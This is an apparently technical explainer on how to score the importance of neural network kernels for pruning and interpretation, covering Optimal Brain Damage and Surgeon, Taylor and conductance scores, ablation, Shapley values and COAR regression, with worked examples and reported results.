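A high share of zeros in a kernel's activations marks it for deletion. Measuring this takes one forward pass per image. Using 50,000 ImageNet images, Hu and colleagues found 631 units in VGG-16 with more than 90% zeros. The average share of zeros per layer ranged from 31% in the second convolution layer to 93% in the last.

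They also tested a LeNet for MNIST with 20 and 50 kernels in its convolution layers and 500 units in its first dense layer. They reduced the 50 kernels to 24 and the 500 units to 252 in four rounds of pruning and retraining. The network shrank by a factor of 3.85, and its accuracy fell from 99.31% to 99.26%.

Pruning many layers at once was much more harmful. When Hu and colleagues pruned the last two groups of convolution layers in VGG-16 together with two dense layers, top-5 accuracy (how often the correct category is among the network's first five guesses) fell from 88.4% to 46.7%. Retraining raised it to 89.6%, but took at least twice as long as after pruning only two layers. The pruned units evidently mattered jointly, even though they often output zero.

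A rarely active kernel can also be essential. If a kernel responds only to one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, at least 99.9% of its outputs are zero on a balanced set of images, even if the network can't recognize that category without it. Conversely, a kernel whose outputs are never zero can be unnecessary. If its feature map equals 10 at every position of every image, the next layer could replace it by adjusting its bias. The survey *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020) contrasts the share of zeros with scores based on a map's variance or entropy. A variance score would identify this constant map, since its variance is zero.

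The share of zeros would barely distinguish the kernels of the 1998 LeNet-5. Its squashing function returns zero only when its input is exactly zero, so nearly every kernel would have a share close to 0%.

### Second derivatives and Optimal Brain Damage

A more principled approach starts from the loss. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1989), define a weight's saliency as the increase in training error when the weight becomes zero. To avoid testing every weight separately, they approximate the error near the trained weights with a Taylor series. If each weight uᵢ changes by Δuᵢ, the error E changes by approximately

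ΔE ≈ Σ gᵢ Δuᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢ Δuᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼ Δuᵢ Δuⱼ (for i ≠ j).

Here gᵢ is the first derivative of the error with respect to weight i, and hᵢⱼ is the second derivative with respect to weights i and j. The second derivatives form the Hessian matrix. Its diagonal entries hᵢᵢ describe how sharply the error curves along each weight, and its off-diagonal entries describe interactions between weights.

Le Cun and colleagues make three assumptions:

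- Training has reached a minimum of the error, so all the first derivatives are zero.
- Interactions between weights are negligible.
- The error is close to quadratic, so higher terms are negligible.

Only the middle sum remains. Setting weight k to zero means Δuₖ = −uₖ, so its saliency is

sₖ = hₖₖ uₖ² / 2.

A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2, while a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 has a saliency of 0.5. Choosing which weight to delete by size would remove the smaller one and do more damage. Because the method ignores interactions between weights, a kernel's score is the sum of its weights' saliencies.

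A backward pass much like ordinary backpropagation computes the diagonal second derivatives with a similar amount of computation. Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network with 2,578 parameters, trained on about 9,300 examples of handwritten and printed digits. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights. The predicted error matched the measured error until they had deleted about 800 parameters, roughly 30%. After that, the measured error grew faster than predicted, partly because interactions between parameters, which the method ignores, became important. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the parameters with almost no change in performance.

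They also inspected the saliencies of an older digit network with 10,000 parameters and found that they could remove its entire second-to-last layer, which held half of the parameters. Removing it raised the mean squared error tenfold on the training set and by 50% on the test set, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. So whether a layer looks important can depend on whether one measures squared error or misclassifications.

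The first assumption often fails in deep networks, where training may stop at a point that isn't a minimum and some curvatures are negative. A weight with negative curvature gets a negative saliency, as if deleting it would lower the error. In ResNet-18, Molchanov and colleagues found that the squared scores agreed well with the effects of real deletions, but pruning with the signed scores, as the 1989 method prescribes, worked poorly without retraining.

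### Why interactions between weights matter

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, object to the second assumption. In every problem they examined, the interactions were comparable in size to the diagonal entries, so leaving them out can lead to deleting the wrong weight. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the whole Hessian matrix H and adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion to keep the error as low as possible. The saliency of weight q becomes

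L_q = w_q² / (2 [H⁻¹]_qq),

where [H⁻¹]_qq is a diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. If there are no interactions, this equals the saliency of Optimal Brain Damage.

Consider three weights, all equal to 1. The first two do nearly the same job, and the third is independent:

H = [1 0.9 0; 0.9 1 0; 0 0 0.5].

| Weight | Optimal Brain Damage | Optimal Brain Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
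| 2 | 0.5 | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Optimal Brain Damage deletes weight 3 and raises the error by 0.25. Optimal Brain Surgeon deletes weight 1 and raises weight 2 from 1 to 1.9 to compensate, so the error rises by only 0.095. Deleting both weights 1 and 2 would raise the error by 1.9, but their diagonal saliencies add up to only 1 and their Optimal Brain Surgeon scores to only 0.19. The scores therefore need recomputing after every deletion.

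Optimal Brain Damage estimates how much the loss increases when a weight is removed and all others stay fixed. Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates how hard the weight is to replace, so two interchangeable weights both score low even when the trained network relies heavily on them. These low scores are useful for pruning but can be misleading as a description of what the network currently computes.

Hassibi and Stork demonstrated the problem on a nine-weight network for exclusive or, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Pruning by weight size, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon still solved the task, and retraining couldn't fix the other two. From other starting weights, the simpler methods sometimes chose correctly, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. On three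 small benchmark problems, networks pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon matched the accuracy of networks trained with weight decay while using 24%, 38% and 10% as many weights.

The drawback is the size of the Hessian. Hassibi and Stork compute its inverse in one pass through the training data, but the computation per example grows with the square of the number of weights. The matrix has 3.6 billion entries for all 60,000 parameters of LeNet-5, but about 2.3 million for the 1,516 parameters of C3 alone, which is easily manageable.

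### The first-order Taylor score

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, keep the first derivatives that Optimal Brain Damage discards. For a feature map z with M positions and a loss C, their score on one image is

Θ = | (1/M) Σ (∂C/∂zₘ) zₘ |.

One way to score a kernel is to multiply each activation in its feature map by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, average the products over the map, and take the absolute value. The result estimates how much the loss would change if the whole map were set to zero. The final score is the average of these values over images, and it can be computed with ordinary backpropagation.

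At a minimum of the loss, the first derivatives average to zero over the training data, which is why Le Cun and colleagues dropped them. But they needn't be zero for each image. If activation times gradient is 3 for one image and −3 for another, the plain average is 0, while the average of the absolute values is 3. The Taylor score averages the absolute values, so it reflects how strongly a kernel affects the loss on individual images, even if its helpful and harmful effects cancel across images.

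To test the score, Molchanov and colleagues deleted each feature map in turn, measured the absolute change in loss, and used rank correlation to compare the resulting ranking with those from scores that need less computation. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Score | VGG-16, birds: within layers | VGG-16, birds: across layers | AlexNet, ImageNet: within layers | AlexNet, ImageNet: across layers |
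|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Mean activation | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Share of zeros | 0.35 | 0.43 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Optimal Brain Damage | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Taylor | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.11 |

The Taylor score is the best or tied for best within layers but fails across layers, because its typical size varies with depth. Dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer raises the correlations across layers to 0.73 and 0.55. On AlexNet, the correlation is still lower than that of the unadjusted weight norm. This normalization also gives every layer the same sum of squared scores, so we can't use the normalized scores to compare whole layers.

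The activation scores do reasonably well on the bird photographs but are almost useless on AlexNet with ImageNet. A score that works for one network may therefore fail for another, and the results from VGG-16 are only weak evidence about LeNet-5.

The 2019 paper found a more serious problem. The original Taylor score had a rank correlation with real deletions of 0.97 across all layers in a VGG network, but only 0.29 in ResNet-101 and 0.47 in DenseNet-201, another network with many skip connections. Its replacement uses γ and β, the trained scale and shift that batch normalization applies to each feature map:

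(γ ∂E/∂γ + β ∂E/∂β)².

Setting both to zero removes the map, so this score is the square of a first-order estimate of the damage. It reached correlations of 0.97 in ResNet-101 and 0.93 in DenseNet-201, compared with 0.59 and 0.30 for the weight norm.

In ResNet-18, measuring before batch normalization instead of after it lowered the correlation from 0.92 to 0.30, probably because batch normalization undoes changes in scale. Doubling a kernel's weights hardly changes the normalized map, so the derivative is close to zero even if removing the kernel would damage the network.

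Molchanov and colleagues used the new score to remove 40% of ResNet-101's operations and 30% of its parameters. The retrained network lost only 0.02 percentage points of accuracy. They recomputed the scores as they pruned. In ResNet-18, computing the scores only once, before pruning, gave clearly worse results.

### From integrated gradients to conductance

A first-order score uses the derivative at the actual image, which can poorly predict the effect of a large change such as deletion. Suppose a hidden unit has activation y = 1.1 and passes through ReLU(y − 1). The output is 0.1 and the derivative is 1, so activation times gradient is 1.1, eleven times the output. The score is too high because the derivative is zero for y below 1.

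Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, avoid this with conductance, which extends integrated gradients to hidden units. Let x be the image, x′ the reference, and F the network's output. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from x′ to x. The share of pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫ (∂F/∂xᵢ) dα.

Now choose a hidden layer with units y₁, y₂ and so on. If every route from the image to the output goes through this layer, a pixel can affect the output only through these units. By the chain rule,

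∂F/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ (∂F/∂yⱼ)(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ).

Each term of this sum is the part of the pixel's effect that flows through one unit. Keeping only the term for unit j and adding up over all pixels gives the unit's conductance:

Cond(yⱼ) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫ (∂F/∂yⱼ)(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) dα.

Pixel i changes at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so adding up (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) over the pixels gives the rate at which yⱼ changes. As *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* proves, the formula therefore simplifies to

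Cond(yⱼ) = ∫ (∂F/∂yⱼ)(dyⱼ/dα) dα.

The conductances of a layer's units sum to the change in output because adding (∂F/∂yⱼ)(dyⱼ/dα) over all the units gives dF/dα, the total rate at which the output changes with α. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′). A kernel's conductance is the sum of the conductances at all positions in its feature map.

In the ReLU example with a reference of zero, y rises from 0 to 1.1, but only the last 0.1 affects the output, so the conductance is correctly 0.1. Conductance also handles the opposite case, where the output has stopped responding, just as integrated gradients does for 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

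The simpler formula makes conductance faster to compute. One takes n small steps from the reference to the image, multiplies the derivative at each step by the change in the unit's value, and adds up the products. The original version was so slow that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images. Even the faster version took 564 seconds with ten steps in a test on MNIST, compared with about 15 seconds for DeepLIFT, which compares an image with a reference without integrating. But DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

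### When a hidden unit goes up and comes down again

The pixels move in a straight line, but the activations of hidden units may not. A first-layer unit applies ReLU or a squashing function to a weighted sum of pixels, so its activation can only rise or only fall along the way. Activations in later layers can do both.

Suppose the output is y₁ × y₂, and both units start at 0. First y₁ rises to 1, then y₂ rises to 1, and finally y₁ returns to 0. The first step doesn't change the output because y₂ is still 0. The second raises the output by 1, and the third lowers it by 1. The conductances are −1 for y₁ and 1 for y₂, which add up to the total change of zero. But y₁ ends at its reference value, so clamping it to that value wouldn't change the output.

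*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that when raising an input never lowers the output, an input that rises from a reference of zero can get a negative share only if some input reverses direction along the path. The paper uses this to refute a claim in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced integrated gradients. The claim is that only methods based on paths without reversals satisfy a certain set of axioms, including the requirement that shares add up to the output difference. It relies on an economics theorem about dividing costs that never fall as demand grows. The theorem doesn't apply to networks, because their output can fall as an input rises. Lundstrom and colleagues restore the result by adding an axiom that rules out negative shares for functions that never decrease.

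Dhamdhere and colleagues defend conductance as a natural consequence of the chain rule and support it with experiments. They don't claim that it is the only reasonable score.

### Conductance and internal influence

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, use the average derivative of an output with respect to a hidden unit:

influence(yⱼ) = average of ∂F/∂yⱼ over a chosen set of inputs.

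The set can be a single image, all images of a category, or the points on the line between a reference and an image. With the last choice, the formula is the conductance formula without the factor dyⱼ/dα. Kernels A, B and C have influence scores of 0.01, −4 and 1. If their reference activations are zero, their conductance scores are 0.1, −2 and 1.

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that omitting the factor can reverse the score's sign. If a hidden unit computes y = −x and the network outputs y, raising the input from 0 to 1 changes the output from 0 to −1. The unit's influence is 1, but its conductance is −1, which matches the change in output.

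Leino and colleagues reply that influence and attribution are different quantities. Influence measures how the output responds to a change in a unit, and raising y does raise the output. They see no reason for these responses to add up to the output difference. They also prefer to average influence over realistic images, because a network can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data, such as the darkened images between a black reference and a photograph.

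Their reply is convincing about what the number means. But conductance is better for dividing credit among kernels, because influence depends on the arbitrary scale of each feature map. It is still fair to object that the inputs conductance uses may be unrealistic.

Both papers report experiments that support their own measures. Leino and colleagues kept only the most influential units in a dense layer of VGG16 and tested how well the reduced network recognized one category. It found 71% of the chainsaw images, compared with 14% for the full network and 21% when they chose units by activation. For some categories, 1% of the units was enough to match the full network. These results favor influence over activation, but the test didn't include conductance or activation times gradient.

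Dhamdhere and colleagues compared all four scores. They used each score to select a few kernels, then trained a simple linear classifier on those kernels' outputs to distinguish five ImageNet categories. The table gives the average accuracy over four such sets of categories.

| Score | 5 kernels | 10 kernels | 20 kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5% | 48.5% | 60.5% |
| Internal influence | 48.5% | 62.2% | 72.5% |
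| Activation × gradient | 56.9% | 76.0% | 84.4% |
| Conductance | 68.9% | 81.6% | 87.8% |

Conductance leads throughout, but by 20 kernels it is only about 3 points ahead of activation times gradient, with roughly 100 test images per set. The test measures whether a kernel's output helps to distinguish categories, which isn't quite the same as whether the original network uses it. Conductance also agrees well with the effects of ablation, but activation times gradient agrees more closely.

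### Uses in 2026

Integrated gradients is still used inside networks for interpretation. The 2026 work on contribution decomposition, for example, uses it to study which kernels contribute together. Simple scores also persist in pruning. The 2026 survey of Koopman methods still treats pruning by weight size as a standard method whose success needs explaining. Asiaee's variance-based score, also from 2026, would account for the small outgoing weight that makes kernel A nearly irrelevant.

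## How are kernels scored by removing them?

Weights, activations and gradients give only indirect evidence of what would happen without a kernel. Removing the kernel tests this directly, which takes little compute in a small network. Testing the 22 kernels in LeNet-5's C1 and C3 requires 23 runs through the test set, one with the network intact and one with each kernel removed.

A kernel's score depends on whether one measures accuracy per category or overall. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units are important for the accuracy of particular categories, but that single units were only slightly more important for overall accuracy than random combinations of units. If removing a kernel reduces accuracy to zero on one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and leaves the others unchanged, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points.

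### Two kernels that do the same job

Suppose kernels A and B are duplicates and the network needs only one of them. Having either or both adds 0.6 to its performance, and a third kernel, C, adds 0.3. The intact network therefore scores 0.9.

| Score | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Performance with no other kernel | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

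Removing A changes nothing because B is still there, and vice versa, so the leave-one-out scores leave out two thirds of the network's performance. The second row instead counts the 0.6 twice. *Advanced deep architecture pruning using single filter performance* (2025) uses this second kind of test on networks such as VGG-11, silencing all the weights of the fully connected layer except those from one kernel.

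A kernel's Shapley value is the average improvement it brings when kernels are added to the network one at a time, taken over all possible orders. A brings an improvement of 0.6 if it is added before B and none if it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so A's Shapley value is 0.3.

The Shapley values are also misleading for pruning. They are equal for all three kernels, although deleting A doesn't reduce performance and deleting C reduces it by 0.3. The leave-one-out scores correctly identify which kernel to delete first, but one has to recompute them before the second deletion because B's score rises to 0.6 once A is gone.

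Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) argue in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* that a single number can't describe both how relevant a kernel is to the task and whether other kernels in its layer could replace it. They measured these properties separately in three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. For relevance, they used the correlation between a kernel's average activation and the margin by which the network scores the correct category above the others. For replaceability, they combined how strongly a kernel responds to variation in its input with how much its feature map overlaps with others in the layer.

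In the trained networks, the strength of a kernel's response had almost no relation to its relevance (an average rank correlation of 0.012 within layers). The correlation was 0.71 in ResNet-18 with random starting weights, so training removes the relation. When Safaai and colleagues pruned the networks, measures of replaceability were more reliable than measures of relevance at predicting which kernels could be removed. In VGG-16, however, weight size was still the best single score.

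Large language models also contain backups that single ablations miss. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well different rankings find the backup attention heads in GPT-2-small, an early language model. An ideal ranking scores 1 and a random one 0.5. Ranking heads by single ablation scored 0.60 to 0.75, while ranking them by their effect when other heads were already ablated scored at least 0.94. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports that backup neurons in two newer language models contribute more when both of the main neurons for a task are ablated than when only one is.

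### The Shapley formula

Let V(S) be the network's performance when only the kernels in the set S are intact. With n kernels in total, the Shapley value of kernel i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of kernels in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the kernels in S join before i. For A, the four possible sets are the empty set, {B}, {C} and {B, C}, with weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. A's improvements are 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0, so its value is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

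The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. It is the only rule with all four of these properties:

- A kernel that never changes the performance of any set gets zero.
- Two kernels that always bring the same improvement get the same score.
- If V is the sum of two measures, each kernel's score is the sum of its scores for those measures.
- The scores add up to the difference in performance between the intact network and the network with every kernel ablated.

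*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) proves that the values are unique in a way that also shows how to compute them. Any V can be written as a weighted sum of simple measures, each of which is 1 when every kernel in a certain group is present and 0 otherwise. For each simple measure, the kernels in the group must share the 1 equally, and all other kernels must get 0. In the example, V is the sum of 0.6 for A, 0.6 for B, −0.6 for the pair {A, B} and 0.3 for C. A gets its own 0.6 plus half of the −0.6, which again gives 0.3.

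Leave-one-out scores have the first three properties but not the fourth, so the mathematical case for preferring Shapley values depends on wanting shares that add up. That is reasonable when dividing credit, but someone who only wants to know which kernel to delete next does not need it.

### A network that computes a maximum

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2020), in *Shapley Values as a Principled Metric for Structured Network Pruning*, compare scores on a network small enough to understand completely. It has four ReLU units and returns the larger of two positive inputs:

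max(x₁, x₂) = ½ ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ½ ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The fourth unit has an outgoing weight of zero, so a good score should mark it as useless. The first two units should get equal scores, and the third should get a higher one, because each of the first two is active for only half of the inputs.

Four of the scores computed from weights, activations and gradients fail this test. The weight norm and the share of zeros give the useless unit some importance, because they do not depend on what happens after the layer. The gradient and the Taylor score are zero for every unit, because the network makes no errors and so the derivatives of the squared error are zero everywhere.

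If both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the increases in mean squared error are easy to work out.

| Unit | Leave-one-out | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| ½ ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | 2.1 | 6.25 |
| ½ ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 2.1 | 6.25 |
| ½ ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 29.2 | 37.5 |
| Fourth unit | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 33.3 | 50 |

The Shapley values add up to 50, the error of a network with no units left. But leave-one-out scores also meet all the requirements for the individual units. Ancona and colleagues didn't include leave-one-out scores in the comparison, so the example supports ablation in general more than it supports Shapley values.

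### Too many sets to try

Exact Shapley values require measuring the network's performance with every set of kernels, and n kernels form 2ⁿ sets. In LeNet-5, C1 has 64 sets and C3 has 65,536, so exact values can be computed for either layer alone. Scoring both layers together would take 4.2 million runs through the test images.

Ancona and colleagues consider exact Shapley values infeasible to compute beyond 15 to 20 units. *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025), which prunes a different type of network, computes them exactly only for small layers, such as those with fewer than eight units. For a language model with 32 layers, *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the number of evaluations as 32 × 2³². Storing the results reduces this to one evaluation per set of layers, which is still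 4.3 billion.

The usual solution is to sample random orders, ablate the kernels one at a time in each order, and record how much performance changes at each step. A kernel's average change approaches its Shapley value as the number of orders grows, and the estimate is unbiased for any number of orders. Each order still needs about one evaluation per kernel.

### The most important kernels in Inception-v3

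Ghorbani and Zou estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 kernels of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. They ablated a kernel by fixing its output at its average over a set of validation images, and they never retrained the network. V was the accuracy on a random batch of 128 images.

Two shortcuts made this possible. Ablating about 10% of the kernels in random order ruined the network's accuracy, so they stopped each run when accuracy fell below a threshold and counted the remaining changes as zero. They also wanted only the top 100 kernels, so they stopped sampling a kernel once it was clearly inside or outside that group. On SqueezeNet, a smaller network, the second shortcut used 8.7% as many samples as ordinary sampling, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988.

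Removing the top 10 kernels of Inception-v3 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random kernels had no effect. More of the top 100 were in early layers, but kernels that mattered for only one category tended to be in later ones.

The network's fragility weakens the protection against duplicates. Suppose A, B and C are three of its thousands of kernels, and removing a kernel makes no difference once a tenth of them are gone. Removing A then matters only if A and B are both in that first tenth and B is removed before A, which happens in about one order in 200. Removing C matters in one order in ten. A's average is 0.6/200 = 0.003 and C's is 0.3/10 = 0.03, so C gets ten times as much credit as A instead of the same amount. Exact Shapley values would show the same gap, so the first shortcut doesn't cause it.

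Ghorbani and Zou also compared their values with conductance.

| Test | Shapley value | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels to remove before Inception-v3 is guessing | 30 | about 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing 20 kernels chosen for that category | 8% | 40% |
| Gender classification of faces after removing harmful kernels (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy on normal images after removing kernels that an attacker exploits (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

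The carousel test used only 25 images to choose the kernels and 25 to test them. The faces came from a collection balanced by gender and skin color, on which SqueezeNet was least accurate for black women. Removing the kernels with the most negative values raised that accuracy from 54.7% to 81.9%. In the last test, an attacker made tiny changes to images to force a chosen wrong answer. Removing 16 kernels reduced the attacker's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that a new attack designed for the altered network would still work.

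Shapley values clearly identify kernels that are jointly essential. The comparison with conductance favors Shapley values somewhat, because they are computed from ablations and Ghorbani and Zou judge both methods by ablation. Scoring Inception-v3 on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each took 21 hours for Shapley values and 19 hours for conductance.

The values also depend on how the network was trained. Ghorbani and Zou trained a second SqueezeNet with dropout, which switches off random kernels during training. Its kernels' values were closer to zero. The network tolerated losing almost half of its kernels when the least valuable were removed first, but removing the 30 most valuable still ruined it.

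### Pruning without retraining

Ancona and colleagues used Shapley values to prune VGG16. They scored one layer at a time, using only five random orders and 100 images. Scoring each layer took between 4 and 22 seconds. They then removed each layer's kernels one by one, starting with the lowest score, and averaged the increase in loss over all steps and layers. Lower numbers in the table are better.

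| Score | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of zeros | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Weight norm | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Gradient | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Taylor | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Random order | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Shapley value | 0.11 | 0.31 |

On CIFAR-10, only the Shapley values did much better than random. They also gave the best accuracy in four tests that pruned several layers without retraining, while the second-best score varied with the dataset and the amount of pruning. Ancona and colleagues found that the gaps shrink as more data become available for retraining, so the choice of score matters most when retraining is impossible.

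For these rankings, Ancona and colleagues scored each kernel by its average Shapley value over images plus twice the standard deviation, because helpful and harmful effects can cancel across images. This adjustment improved the results considerably, but the scores no longer add up as plain Shapley values do. They don't report how the same adjustment would affect the other scores, so some of the advantage may come from the adjustment.

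Negative scores can also be used to choose which units to remove. Ancona and colleagues computed Shapley values for the units of untrained dense networks on MNIST, then removed every unit whose average value was negative. The best resulting network, still untrained, classified 50% of the test digits correctly, compared with about 10% before the removal.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended Shapley values to outputs made up of many numbers, such as images. They gave each of the 1,987 kernels in a face-generating network a separate score for every pixel. The network's first layers contributed to whole facial features and its last layers to edges and textures, the reverse of the usual order in classifiers.

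In dense MNIST networks, they also compared Shapley values with the size of each unit's weights. The correlation was close to zero in networks with about 50 hidden units and no penalty on large weights, but high in networks of all sizes trained with such a penalty. Whether weight size is a good substitute for ablation can therefore depend on how the network was trained. Training also affects how many units a network relies on. Removing the top 40 of 200 units reduced the penalized networks to guessing but left the unpenalized one with 50% accuracy.

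### Fitting a linear model to random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, approach scoring as a prediction problem. Good scores should predict what the network will do after someone ablates any given set of kernels. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), works in two steps for each image:

1. Ablate a random set of kernels and record the margin, which is the network's score for the correct category minus its highest score for any other. Repeat this many times with new random sets.
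2. Use linear regression to find a constant b and a weight wⱼ for each kernel, so that b plus the weights of the intact kernels comes as close as possible to the recorded margins.

The weight wⱼ is the kernel's score. To test the scores, Shah and colleagues ablated new random sets of kernels and calculated the correlation between predicted and actual margins.

| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
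|---|---|---|
| Kernels | 2,306 | 22,720 |
| Share ablated at a time | 10% | 5% |
| Random sets | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Correlation for unseen sets | 0.74 | 0.65 |

In ResNet-50, leave-one-out scores were the best of the four alternatives, with a correlation of only 0.34. Conductance and internal influence had low correlations in both networks. By squared correlation, COAR accounts for about 42% of the variation in the margins and leave-one-out for about 12%. A linear model therefore captures much of the effect of removing 1,136 kernels at once, but leaves more than half of the variation unexplained.

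COAR's advantage doesn't come from using more computation. Leave-one-out needs 22,720 ablations in ResNet-50, and COAR still did better with 20,000.

The COAR scores of A, B and C depend on how many kernels are ablated at a time. A matters only in runs where B is missing. If each kernel is missing from a fraction α of the runs, independently of the others, A's regression weight is 0.6 × α.

| Share ablated at a time | A | B | C |
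|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first row matches the leave-one-out scores and the last row matches the Shapley values. At the 5% that Shah and colleagues used for ResNet-50, COAR gives duplicates only a little more credit than leave-one-out does. Ablating half of the kernels would solve this in the example, but it would destroy a real ResNet's accuracy. In their experiments, accuracy already fell significantly when 15% of a ResNet's kernels were ablated.

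The scores also predict best when the share of kernels removed is the same as it was when the scores were fitted. In ResNet-18, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.70 when 12.5% of the kernels were removed, and to 0.68 at 15%.

### Editing a network with the scores

COAR scores can identify kernels that matter for some images and not for others. Shah and colleagues computed the scores for ten images of chain-link fences and 50 random images, then looked for kernels whose scores differed most between the two groups. Ablating eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 kernels lowered its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, while its overall accuracy stayed about the same.

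They also repaired a ResNet-18 that had learned to associate a blue square with airplanes. Half of the airplane pictures in its training data contained the square, so adding it to other pictures made the network classify them as airplanes and lowered its accuracy to 37%. Ablating 25 kernels raised accuracy on pictures with the square to 84% and changed accuracy on normal pictures by at most one point. In a classifier of hair color, ablating 26 kernels raised accuracy for blond men from 47% to 85%, but overall accuracy dropped by 5%.

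Shah and colleagues tested these edits on images they hadn't used to choose the kernels, so the results are strong evidence that the scores are useful. They don't show that the eight kernels detect fences, because a kernel could also matter by suppressing a competing category.

### Are interactions worth modeling?

A linear model can't represent a component that matters only when another is missing. *ProxySPEX* (2025) adds terms for groups of components that act together. It scored attention heads in a language model with 8 billion parameters and used the scores to decide which heads to keep. The resulting models answered history questions more accurately than models pruned using a linear fit.

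*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found interactions unnecessary for the narrower task of identifying the five heads most important for arithmetic word problems. Its linear method searched all 1,024 heads of a similar model with 300 evaluations. The heads it found were about as important as those *ProxySPEX* found by searching only 96 heads with 500 evaluations. Interactions probably matter more for removing many components than for finding a few essential ones.

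*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) replaces the single score with a probability distribution over sets of ablated units, which gives higher probability to sets whose removal leaves the network able to do its task. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) applies Shapley values to networks that learn one task after another, ranking neurons by importance instead of dividing them into important and unimportant.

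### What goes in the kernel's place?

A network can't run with a kernel's output missing, so every ablation replaces that output with something else. Shah and colleagues point out that this makes ablation a replacement rather than a removal. The replacement can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, which may cause part of the damage.

Even "setting a kernel to zero" can mean different things. Shah and colleagues set the kernel's weights to zero, but in a ResNet, batch normalization then subtracts the feature map's usual mean and divides by its usual standard deviation. If these are −4 and 2, and the trained scale and shift are 1 and 0, a map of zeros becomes a map of 2s.

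The main alternatives to replacing a kernel's output with zero are to replace it with its average, its output for another image chosen at random, or the constant that does the least damage. The table compares them for three kernels with output y, using the mean squared change in the network's output.

| Kernel's output y | Network's output | Zero | Average | Random image | Best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
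| Always 10 | y | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | Distance of y from 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | y | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Only the third kernel passes on information that affects the network's output. The first always produces the same number, and the second produces either 0 or 2, which makes no difference because both are the same distance from 1. Yet zero ablation gives the first kernel by far the highest score. Average ablation ranks the second kernel equal to the third because it replaces the second kernel's output with its average, 1, which the kernel never produces.

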